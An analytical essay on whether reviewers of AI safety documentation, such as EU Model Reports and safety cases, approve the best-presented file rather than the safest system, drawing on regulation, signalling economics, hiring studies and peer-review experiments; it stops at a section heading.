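# When reviewers approve the best-documented case rather than the safest system

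## What reviewers are given and what they must decide

Much safety regulation relies on documents. A drug agency decides on a new medicine mainly from trial data that the manufacturer has compiled. A building department works from drawings, a journal from a manuscript, and a factory certifier largely from the factory's own records. Developers of the most capable AI systems now write comparable documents, and regulators, customers and company boards rely on them. In all these settings, the applicant writes the account and knows far more about what is under review than the reviewer does. A reviewer may therefore approve the best-documented case rather than the safest system. How often that happens and how much harm it does are empirical questions.

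When a large developer releases a new general-purpose AI model, it should send a "Model Report" to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The report describes the model's architecture and training, the results of all evaluations that bear on large-scale risks, and the safeguards and their limitations. It also gives a detailed justification for the developer's conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer adds at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators.

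The developer must submit all this by the time the model goes on the market, though the office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer sends a shorter interim report. So the official may start reading when the public is already using the model. The official also has few colleagues. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy group Pour Demain judged the office's projected staffing inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

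The official cannot see, for example, which tests the developer considered but never ran. The report must describe how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, but the official has only the developer's word for how hard they tried. If engineers argued over the release, the report need not mention it. The samples are random, but the developer drew them. An official who wants to know more about any of this has to ask, and must rely on the document to work out what to ask about.

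The *file* is everything an applicant submits in writing, including the argument, evidence, data summaries and forms. *Merit* is what the review is meant to secure, such as the safety of a system or the soundness of a piece of research. *Presentation* is the clarity, structure, completeness and polish of the file, as distinct from the strength of its evidence. A *false approval* occurs when a reviewer approves something that lacks the required merit, and a *false refusal* occurs when a reviewer rejects something that has it. The official's first reading is a *document-only review*, with no independent examination of the system. In a *high-access review*, outsiders also have access to the system, internal data and staff.

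### What "good documentation" runs together

People who call a file well documented may mean that it reads well, that it is complete, or that its evidence is strong. These qualities often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose that two companies each claim that their model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon. One reports the results of a multiple-choice virology quiz in a polished document with every section filled in. The other ran a human uplift study, which compares how far people get on a task with and without the model, but wrote it up badly and left the section on internal governance blank. Samwald and colleagues list both question sets and uplift studies as evaluation methods, so neither company has done anything irregular. But the uplift study bears much more directly on the claim, because it measures help to novices, whereas the quiz measures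 what the model knows. The only fault at issue here is treating polish and completeness as strength of evidence, as a reviewer would by finding the quiz more convincing because its document is tidier.

Reviewers reasonably want a clear and complete file. A missing section may hide a bad result, and reviewers can't find the flaws in an argument they can't follow. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases partly because setting out the argument explicitly should help developers and third parties spot its shortcomings. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A polished file may also be informative, if careful engineers tend to write careful files.

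### Three strengths of the claim

The complaint that reviewers reward paperwork has three versions of differing strength, and its supporters often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

The mildest form of the claim is that reviewers approve the better presented of two equally good applications more often. A researcher can test this by keeping merit fixed and varying the presentation, for instance by giving reviewers two versions of the same paper that differ only in the writing. If the reviewers are assigned to versions at random and their verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the writing caused the difference. But because merit does not vary, this experiment cannot show how large the effect of presentation is compared with that of merit.

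A bolder claim is that presentation affects approval more than merit does. The usual evidence is the *covert test*, in which someone submits a fake or deliberately flawed application to see whether reviewers catch it. If a worthless product with a good file passes, merit was not necessary for approval in that case. But the reviewers might also have approved a worthless product with a poor file, which would mean they were not checking. Showing that presentation outweighs merit would also require submitting sound products with poor files and finding that they fail more often than worthless products with good files.

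Covert tests are also harder to interpret because a fake file normally contains fake data. A reviewer deceived by that data has relied on what looked like strong evidence, so the error has more to do with trusting the applicant than with polish. Applications with flaws visible on the page are better evidence of whether polish sways reviewers. The relative influence of presentation and substance also depends on the range of cases. The difference between a clear file and an unreadable one could easily matter more than the difference between two nearly identical drugs, but much less than the difference between a drug and a placebo.

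The most important claim for safety is that relying on presentation leads to unsafe approvals. To test it, researchers have to follow approvals to their outcomes (accidents, withdrawals, retractions) and check whether submissions approved because they were well presented did worse than others with similar evidence. This is hard because serious harm is rare and may come years later, and because there is no record of how a refused product would have performed. Even for safety cases, which the nuclear and aviation industries have long used, Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence of efficacy, and they note that the nature of risk makes such evidence difficult to produce. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but their opinion is weaker support than outcome data would be.

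One of these claims can be true while another is false. Presentation could sway many verdicts without doing harm, if the well-presented systems are mostly the better ones. It could also cause unsafe approvals even if it counted for much less than merit, because a small influence is enough to get a borderline system approved.

### The documents that AI companies write

Besides the safety case, three kinds of document matter for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). A *model card* is a document a developer publishes on a model's uses, tests and limits; developers call the long ones system cards. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A *risk report* is a company's periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own models.

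| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What decision depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The developer, for one system | An internal or outside reviewer, then the board or a regulator | Whether to build or release that system |
| Model card or system card | The developer, for one model, usually at release | Customers, researchers, the public, regulators | Whether and how to use the model; whether the developer has disclosed what it must |
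| Frontier safety framework | The developer, for all its frontier models | Its own staff, regulators, the public | Which tests to run, and what to do when a model crosses a threshold |
| Risk report | The developer, at intervals | Its leadership, outside reviewers, in some cases a government office | Whether current safeguards are good enough to carry on |

The safety case is the most demanding of the four, because it requires the developer to argue for an outcome. According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer must explain why the evidence is sufficient, not just collect relevant information or complete a checklist of good practices, and the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. In their illustrative sketch, the developer sets out to show that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. A framework doesn't require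 such an argument. A company can follow its framework exactly and still release something dangerous if it set the thresholds wrong, so a safety case that relies on a framework must also justify the thresholds.

The EU's Model Report has much of the content of a system card, but the developer must also justify the conclusion that the risk is acceptable, as in a safety case. It therefore does not fully match any one row.

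The developer is the author in every row of the table, and often also makes the decision. "Approval" here therefore often means that a company decides to go ahead and outsiders with the power to object do not. Excessive trust in presentation would be harder to detect than in drug regulation, because it would show up as questions that nobody asked.

### The legal position in December 2026

None of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice requires a public authority to approve an AI model before its release. They differ in what a developer must hand over and what can happen afterwards.

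California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026, the date given in the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they release each new model, and a system card can serve as that report. Every three months, or on another schedule they specify, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office must review reports of critical safety incidents, but the statute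 does not require it to review frameworks, transparency reports or risk summaries.

The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. A developer that submits complete documents, truthfully reports thin evidence and follows its own framework has arguably complied. An analysis for a California Assembly committee described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach".

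The governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, but the act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the original text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, so the core duties are again to publish a framework and a transparency report. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. One provision resembles a licence. Under the bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the administrative costs. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners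 and contact persons, and need not mention safety.

Illinois has gone beyond publication with a law, signed by its governor in July 2026, that requires large AI companies to undergo yearly independent audits as well as write risk frameworks, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In September 2026, the bill was still a proposal.

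The EU code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under that chapter, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them, and proceeds only if the model meets them. The AI Office receives the Model Report but does not grant approval.

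The office does have strong powers after a model is released. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information or model access, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission says its first tool of choice is talks with developers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and it reserves these powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. The official with the Model Report is therefore deciding whether anything in the file warrants a further question, not whether the model may be released.

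## Working out how much a good file tells you

An official reading a Model Report has to decide how much a good file should reassure them. That depends more on how often the developer of an unsafe system could have produced an equally good file than on how good the file is.

Suppose 100 AI systems await review, 80 of them safe and 20 unsafe, and the reviewer can see only whether each system's file is good. Developers of safe systems produce a good file 90% of the time, and developers of unsafe ones 30% of the time. (These rates are illustrations, not estimates.) A reviewer who approves every system with a good file passes 72 safe systems and 6 unsafe ones, so 7.7% of the approvals are unsafe. The reviewer also turns down 8 safe systems because their files are poor, and these are false refusals. If the reviewer approved everything, 20% of the approvals would be unsafe, so reading the files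 cuts the unsafe share by more than half.

Suppose that every developer gets help with writing, from consultants or from an AI model. The rate of good files rises to 95% for safe systems and 80% for unsafe ones, although the systems have not changed. The reviewer's rule now passes 76 safe systems and 16 unsafe ones, so 17.4% of the approved systems are unsafe, which is not much better than approving everything. False refusals fall from 8 to 4, so a reviewer who hears mostly from disappointed applicants could easily conclude that the process has improved.

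The reviewer then adds a test of the system itself, which 70% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones fail. On average, 72.2 of the 76 safe systems with good files pass, as do 4.8 of the 16 unsafe ones. The unsafe share among approved systems drops to 6.2%. False refusals rise to 7.8, of which 4 are due to poor files and 3.8 to the test. The table includes three other policies for comparison.

| What the reviewer requires | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Unsafe share of approvals | False refusals |
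|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| Good file, no writing help | 72 | 6 | 7.7% | 8 |
| Good file, with writing help | 76 | 16 | 17.4% | 4 |
| Good file with writing help, plus the test | 72.2 | 4.8 | 6.2% | 7.8 |
| The test alone | 76 | 6 | 7.3% | 4 |
| Good file without writing help, plus the test | 68.4 | 1.8 | 2.6% | 11.6 |

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which safe systems produce it divided by the rate at which unsafe ones do. Before the writing help, a good file was three times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one (90% against 30%), so it tripled the odds that a system was safe, from 4:1 to 12:1. After the help, the ratio is only 1.19, and a good file raises the odds only to 4.75:1. A passed test has a ratio of about 3.2 whether or not the developer had help with the file. Multiplying the ratios assumes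 that errors in the test are independent of the file. If a developer can tune an unsafe system to the test as well as make its file look good, the true unsafe share is higher than 6.2%.

### When the remaining risk is low enough

Whether 6.2% is acceptable depends on the benefit of approving a safe system, B, and the loss from approving an unsafe one, L, both measured against refusing. If the chance that a system is unsafe is p, approving it brings (1 − p)B − pL on average. This is positive only when p is below B/(B + L), so the reviewer should approve below that limit and refuse above it. The rule already accounts for false refusals, because refusing a safe system forgoes B.

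If an unsafe approval does 20 times as much harm as a safe one does good, L = 20B and the limit is 1/21, or 4.8%. Approving on the original files (7.7%), on the files with writing help (17.4%) or on those files plus the test (6.2%) all exceed it. Approving on the original files, for instance, produces 72 safe and 6 unsafe approvals, which bring 72B in benefits and 120B in losses, so refusing everyone would have been better. Of the policies in the table, only the test combined with files written without help is under the limit. The writing help has therefore turned a workable procedure into one that does more harm than good, even though the test is just as accurate.

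Two reviewers can agree about the evidence in the same file and still reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about L. Approving on the original files makes sense as long as L is less than 12 times B. If L is 1,000 times B, as it might be for a system that could contribute to a catastrophe, the limit falls to about 0.1%. With starting odds of 4 to 1, the evidence as a whole would then have to be 250 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, but the best combination in the table is only 9.5 times as likely.

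The starting odds matter as much, and a reviewer of AI systems rarely knows them. If 95 of the 100 systems were safe, 4.2% of those approved on files with writing help would be unsafe, just inside the 4.8% limit. A reviewer who assumes most systems are safe can therefore justify approving on very weak evidence. Buhl and colleagues advise readers of a safety case to start by assuming the system is unsafe, which guards against this.

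### Merit and documentation skill

Real files vary by degree, and a slightly richer model allows for that. Let the quality of a file be

F = wM + √(1 − w²)D,

where M is the merit of the system and D is the developer's skill at documentation. M and D are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The square root keeps F on the same scale. The number w, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between file quality and merit. At w = 1 the file reveals merit exactly, and at w = 0 it is no better than a lottery.

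Suppose a reviewer approves the top fifth of files. If file scores are normally distributed, the approved files average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. A fraction w of that advantage carries over to merit, so the approved systems average 1.4w standard deviations above the mean in merit. If w is 0.5, they average 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in merit, while their developers average 1.2 above it in documentation skill, and about 22% of the approved systems have below-average merit.

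The two influences are equal when w is about 0.71. Below that, documentation skill affects who gets approved more than merit does, which is one precise way to state the claim that documentation counts for more. But a reviewer with a w of 0.5 still does far better by reading the files than by drawing lots, so a review can be worth holding even when documentation outweighs merit.

### Why a reviewer may do better to discount the file

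Applicants respond to whatever reviewers reward, so w can change. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people who differ in their *natural action*, what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their *gaming ability*, how easily they can improve on that action for show. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. For a safety file, the natural action might be the account a developer would write for its own engineers. Gaming ability might come from an experienced regulatory affairs team, or from a willingness to leave out awkward results.

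Gaming makes a file less informative because some developers do more of it than others. If every developer inflated its file by the same amount, the reviewer could subtract that amount. When some inflate a lot and others hardly at all, the reviewer can't tell whether a good file reflects a good system or just inflation.

Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how a reviewer should respond to gaming. In their model, the observed quality of a file is x = η + mβγ, where η is the quality it would have had without gaming, γ is the applicant's gaming ability, m is how easy the material is to manipulate, and β is the weight the reviewer gives to x. The more weight the reviewer gives the file, the more applicants game it. The reviewer wants to score each applicant as close to η as possible.

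In their worked example, η and γ are uncorrelated, both have a variance of 1, and m is 1. A naive reviewer sets β at 1, which would be right if nobody gamed. Applicants respond, the files become less informative, and the reviewer lowers the weight. If both sides keep adjusting, β settles at 0.68, which is the right weight for the files that applicants write in response to it. Yet the reviewer would do better still with 0.59. After a correction for average inflation, the mean squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴, which is 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and 0.29 at 0.59. At full weight the error is 1, the same as if the reviewer ignored the files.

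A reviewer who lowers the weight slightly from 0.68 loses almost no accuracy on the existing files, because 0.68 is the best weight for them. The lower weight also discourages gaming, which makes the files more informative. Lowering the weight to 0.59 reduces the error modestly, by about 9%, but the reduction can be much larger when the applicants who are best at gaming tend to have the least merit.

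The reviewer will find it hard to keep to the lower weight. Once applicants respond to the weight of 0.59 by writing more honest files, the reviewer will see that these files deserve a weight of 0.74 and will want to rely on them more. Applicants who expect this will game more from the start, and the benefit disappears. The reviewer therefore has to commit in advance, for instance by publishing a scoring rule that caps what the written argument can contribute. Frankel and Kartik point out that competing colleges can't easily do this with admission tests, because any college that underused the scores would choose worse students than its rivals. By the same logic, a single regulator is better placed to discount developers' files than competing customers are.

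They also advise discounting material most heavily where it is easiest to manipulate. For example, a credit score should rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's history and less on current card use if the history is harder to manipulate. This gives a reviewer of AI systems a reason to discount the prose more than the test data.

Frankel and Kartik consider only rules in which the score rises in a straight line with the file. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, allow any rule and reach a harsher result for an employer choosing among job applicants. The more applicants differ in their ability to manipulate their written materials, the closer the best rule comes to ignoring those materials and choosing on credentials and work history. Written materials keep a small role as an optional second route for applicants whose records would otherwise exclude them. Qian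 and Yu count the effort applicants waste on manipulation against a rule, which an AI safety reviewer might not. They also assume that, among applicants with equal records, skill at manipulation is unrelated to hidden quality.

### What happened when cover letters became cheap

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a large natural experiment in the labour market. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com, which drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application had a price bid and a short cover letter. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote the letter at the click of a button. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

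Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it engaged with the particular job. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, that had fallen to $14.85. The early employers valued tailoring to the job. When Galdin and Silbert separately scored general qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone, they found no statistically significant effect on hiring.

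Employers had good reason to lose interest. Before ChatGPT, hired workers were 1.7 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating for each extra point their letter scored on the scale. Afterwards the link was indistinguishable from zero. The later sample has only 1,659 hires, but even the upper end of its margin of error, about half a percentage point, is far below the earlier figure. Letters' scores varied more than before, but the variation no longer reflected applicants' effort. Among applicants who used the platform's tool, those who spent longer on a letter tended to get lower scores.

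Galdin and Silbert also report that without informative letters, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation based on data from before ChatGPT. It removed all the information in the letters, which is a more extreme change than the one that took place.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked at what employers on the same platform did over eight months around the launch of the writing tool. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring or in the rate at which workers completed jobs, though they call this result preliminary. Employers, and especially experienced ones, seem to have noticed quickly that letters had lost their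 value and turned to evidence that is harder to fake. Galdin has suggested going further, with live tests or a contract for the first tenth of the job, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

This reassurance applies only partly to reviewers of AI systems. Employers could fall back on records of past jobs, but a new model has no such record when its developer releases it. An employer who ends up with a weaker worker also tends to pay less, which is why employers in the simulation ended up very slightly better off. The public gets no such compensation when reviewers approve an unsafe system.

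A cover letter takes a minute or two to write and contains little besides prose, but a safety file should also contain test results. Being able to draft text easily does not make a proper uplift study any easier to run. Research papers are like safety files in this respect, and AI models can polish them just as easily.

### When a good file is evidence of competence

The Freelancer.com data also support the other side. Before ChatGPT, most applicants read the advertisement and wrote their letter in under two minutes, yet Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.55 between letter quality and worker ability. With w set to 0.55, the workers who wrote the top fifth of letters would have averaged 0.77 standard deviations above the mean in ability. Able workers evidently found it easier to write a good letter. Similarly, a developer that keeps orderly records and understands its own system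 should find it easier to write a clear file, and one that can't say which version of the model it tested may have been careless elsewhere too.

This argument holds only if the signal model drops its assumption that M and D are independent. With w at 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 between merit and documentation skill, the average merit of the top fifth rises from 0.7 to 1.09 standard deviations. But the correlation could also be negative, for example if companies pay for regulatory specialists by spending less on safety engineering. At −0.5, the average merit of the top fifth is only 0.12, and the files tell the reviewer almost nothing about merit. The positive correlation also has to hold among developers that look equally capable in other respects, since otherwise the file adds nothing to what the reviewer already knows. It is likely to be weaker if the people who built the system did not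 write the file.

Frankel and Kartik identify two conditions under which a reviewer should give manipulable material more weight instead of less. One is that the reviewer values gaming ability itself. In the version of their model with m equal to 1 and uncorrelated traits, the reviewer should give the material more weight when gaming ability makes up over 38% of the target. An employer hiring a technical writer might be in that position. A safety reviewer would be in it only if they believed that skill at presenting a case is a large part of what keeps a system safe.

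Evidence from Brazil shows that a measure can stay informative when the stakes are high. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The score gap between richer and poorer students was wider when the stakes were high, as one would expect if wealthier families paid for preparation. But the high-stakes scores also better predicted how students did at university. Whatever went into preparing for the exam apparently helped students later, or was associated with something that did. Preparing a safety file might have similar value, but a study of students can't show that.

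Even help with writing can make a signal more informative if it mainly helps those with merit. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT and asked employers and investors to judge their expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4–9% overall, because it made pitches by experts and non-experts more alike. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators became more accurate.

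In the numerical example, the help raised the rate of good files by 5 points for safe systems and by 50 for unsafe ones, which is the less favourable pattern. If it had raised the rates to 99% and 32%, the unsafe share would have fallen slightly, from 7.7% to 7.5%, and false refusals would have dropped from 8 to fewer than 1. This could happen if the main obstacle for developers of safe systems were poor English or unfamiliarity with the format.

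The other condition that Frankel and Kartik identify is that the effort of preparing the material is valuable in itself. This is the theory behind the common belief that writing a safety file uncovers hazards. An engineer who has to explain why a safeguard will hold may discover that it won't, and fix it. Writing the file then improves the system, and a reviewer who gives files more weight encourages more of that work. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to have this benefit, though on little empirical evidence.

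In the numerical example, writing the files would have to lead developers to find and repair at least 7 of the 20 unsafe systems for approval on the original files alone to get under the 4.8% limit. That is conceivable if the engineers write the file while they can still change the design and management lets them report what they find. It is much less likely if a separate team writes the file just before release, or if an AI model drafts the argument and no engineer has to work through it.

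## What peer review rewards when only the writing changes

The studies of cover letters tracked a whole market as writing became easier. In *Writing matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) instead ran a controlled experiment that changed only the writing of economics papers.

The researchers collected 30 papers from 22 PhD students at New Zealand universities, who got free editing in return. Two professional editors spent a total of six hours on each paper, one working on its structure and the other on its sentences. They concentrated on the title, abstract and introduction. Thirty economists then each judged five papers in the original version and five different papers in the edited version, without knowing that any had been edited. The economists all had doctorates and experience as referees, and four were journal editors. Separately, 18 writing experts rated the writing of the edited versions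 0.6 standard deviations higher, so the editing had improved the writing.

The economists rated the overall quality of the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations higher, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Their stated chance of accepting a paper for a general economics conference rose by 8.4 percentage points, from 58.8%.

| Economists' judgement | All papers | Poorly written originals | Well-written originals |
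|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (standard deviations) | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.12 |
| Chance of accepting it for a conference (points) | +8.4 | +11.1 | +5.8 |
| Chance of desk-rejecting it as a journal editor (points) | −5.1 | −6.0 | −4.2 |
| Chance that a good journal will publish it (points) | +4.1 | +5.1 | +3.0 |

None of the changes for well-written papers is statistically significant, and neither are the changes in desk rejection (rejecting a paper without sending it to referees). Feld and colleagues conclude that editing is particularly useful for poorly written papers. That is plausible, but chance could easily produce differences as large as those between the last two columns.

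The economists barely noticed the better writing. Their ratings of it rose by only 0.2 standard deviations, a third as much as the writing experts' ratings, and 6 of the 30 guessed that the study was about writing. Yet the economists gave the research itself more credit. Reviewers who don't notice this influence will find it hard to allow for it.

### What the editing may have changed

The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes per paper, which Feld and colleagues argue resembles how conference committees and journal editors make a first selection. A referee who spends a day on a paper has more chance to get past a bad introduction, so the effect may well be smaller in a full review. The acceptance figures are also hypothetical, because the economists were not choosing papers for a real conference. Students wrote the papers, and only four of them were native English speakers. No journal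 had accepted any of the papers, so the editors probably had more to fix than they would in professional work.

The edits may have changed more than the writing, even though the editors were told to leave the technical content alone, the students checked that their meaning had survived, and the research team confirmed it. The editing guideline, which Feld and colleagues excerpt in a working-paper version, required the abstract to state the research question, the method and the main findings. An economist with four minutes to read could then find a result that the original may have hidden, so some of the higher ratings may have come from better-informed judges. The guideline also told editors to remove hedging unless readers might get the wrong idea without it, which could have made some findings look firmer than they were. The experiment can't separate these two effects, which matters for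 reviewers of safety files because they should want findings stated up front but be wary of lost qualifications.

Lines and Ross work for Write Limited, which was paid NZ$7,500 to do the editing, and Feld occasionally freelances as an editor. They registered the design in advance and published their data, which limits how far these interests could have shaped the result. The only earlier experiment they found on how scientists judge the writing in academic papers had the opposite result. In 1980, J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts preferred the harder-to-read versions. His sample was tiny and he did the rewriting himself, so the newer result deserves more weight, but it is still one study of 30 papers.

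### How much the writing counts beside the research

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would lift a paper from the middle of the ratings to about the 58th percentile, which is enough to matter near a cut-off. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite a finding that having once been a colleague of an editor at the *Journal of Human Resources* raises an author's chance of avoiding desk rejection by 3.7 percentage points.

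If half the papers had the 0.2 advantage from editing, it would account for only 1% of the variance in ratings. But this understates the role of writing, because six hours of editing closes only part of the gap between bad and good prose. If 0.6 standard deviations of better writing raise the rating by 0.2, a full standard deviation should raise it by about 0.34, assuming the effect grows in proportion. Differences in writing would then account for about 11% of the variance in ratings.

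The bolder claim, that presentation affects approval more than merit does, would therefore require merit to account for less than 11% of the variance. That seems unlikely, since the papers varied substantially in academic quality. But the experiment had no measure of merit apart from the economists' own ratings, and some of the remaining 89% comes from disagreement and from some judges being stricter than others. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the effect on quality of roughly 0.01 to 0.40. At the top of that range, writing would account for over 40% of the variance. The experiment is good evidence for the mildest claim, that the better presented of two equally good files does better, but it doesn't prove the bolder one.

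### Errors planted in good papers

Another approach is to add errors to the research and leave the presentation unchanged. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three published papers on randomised trials. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

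The count of missed errors overstates how often a bad paper would get through. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the first report on the trial, gives the reviewers' recommendations. All three papers were poor enough to deserve rejection. Among reviewers who went on to later rounds, 70% recommended rejecting the first paper, as did 58% of those who dropped out. About three quarters of the untrained group recommended rejecting each of the later papers. A reviewer needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper, and some may have stopped looking once they found one.

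Between a quarter and two fifths of untrained reviewers did not recommend rejection, though many of them may have asked for revisions. They had found fewer errors than the reviewers who recommended it. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had noticed its biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. This suggests that reviewers mostly acted on the flaws they saw, and that their main weakness was failing to see them. Reviewers who worked through a self-taught training package found about one more major error on the second paper than the untrained group, but by the third paper the difference was no longer statistically significant.

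The trial does not show that good prose hid the errors. Every test paper began as a published article, and no reviewer got a badly written version for comparison. The reviewers also knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them more or less careful. Still, organisations could test safety reviewers with the same method, because it directly measures what share of the errors in a file a reader finds.

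### Fake papers with visible flaws

In a better-known test, described in *Science*'s *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), John Bohannon covertly sent versions of an invented cancer study to 304 open-access journals that charge authors a fee on publication. The data were fake, but reviewers could see the study's flaws in the paper itself. According to a caption, a molecule slowed cell growth more at higher doses, but the graph showed the same modest effect at every dose. The treated cells had received a large amount of ethanol, which is toxic to cells, and the comparison cells had not. In a second experiment, meant to show that the molecule made cells more sensitive to radiation, the comparison cells got no radiation.

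By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted Bohannon's paper and 98 had rejected it, a 62% acceptance rate. Of the 106 journals that visibly reviewed it, 70% accepted it, and most of their reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language. Reviewers commented on the scientific problems in only 36 submissions, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. When reviewers raised a serious scientific problem, Bohannon sent back a revision with more photographs of lichens, fancier formatting and extra detail on methods, but did not fix the fatal flaws.

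Bohannon's results are mostly evidence that journals did not check the paper, rather than that they reward presentation. About 60% of the decisions showed no sign of peer review. The journals earned money by accepting papers, and 137 of the 304 publishers were on a librarian's list of suspected predatory publishers. Among publishers that reached a decision, those on the list accepted the paper 82% of the time, compared with 45% for those in a directory of supposedly credible journals. The prose was also not especially good, because Bohannon had run the text through Google Translate into French and back, then corrected the worst mistakes, to make it read like the work of a non-native speaker.

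The test also lacked two comparisons. Bohannon sent no sound paper in poor prose, so he could not show that presentation outweighed merit. He also sent nothing to traditional subscription journals. He acknowledged this limitation to Retraction Watch, saying that those journals take too long to reply for him to have gathered a representative sample (*Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers*, 2013). His results do show how a review can become a check of presentation when nobody looks at the science, because only the formatting is left to comment on.

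### When language models do the polishing

Most of this evidence comes from before ChatGPT, when polished prose still took skill or money. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, asked whether such prose still indicates good research. They gathered 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post online themselves) dated January 2018 to June 2024 from three large repositories. To identify papers written with the help of a language model, they compared the words in each abstract with those in earlier human-written abstracts and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them.

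They scored writing as more complex if it had longer sentences and words with more syllables. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. The same reversal appeared when they replaced publication with referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

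Complexity is an odd measure of polish, since the editors in the experiment by Feld and colleagues made introductions slightly simpler, from a reading level of grade 15.3 to 14.7, and ratings went up. Both results can hold, since authors with more to say may write more complex papers while any given paper still benefits from simplification. So Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether papers that sound academic are better, and did not test clarity. They did find the same reversal for promotional language.

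Their measure of quality also depends on reviewers. If reviewers had learned to recognise and dislike a language model's style, complex machine-written papers would fare worse even if the research was just as good. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, and they note that their method uses only abstracts and misses authors who edit the machine's text heavily. Their data end in June 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then. The reversal is well supported as a pattern in that period, but their statement that complex machine-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions" is only one explanation for it.

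Kusumegi and colleagues also estimate that authors who adopted language models then posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository. They worry that editors, with more to read and no longer able to judge papers by their prose, will rely on authors' reputations and institutions. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly gave more weight to reputation scores. In research, relying on reputation would hurt newcomers and people at less famous universities, including many of the non-native English speakers whom language models had helped the most.

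### A conference changes its rules

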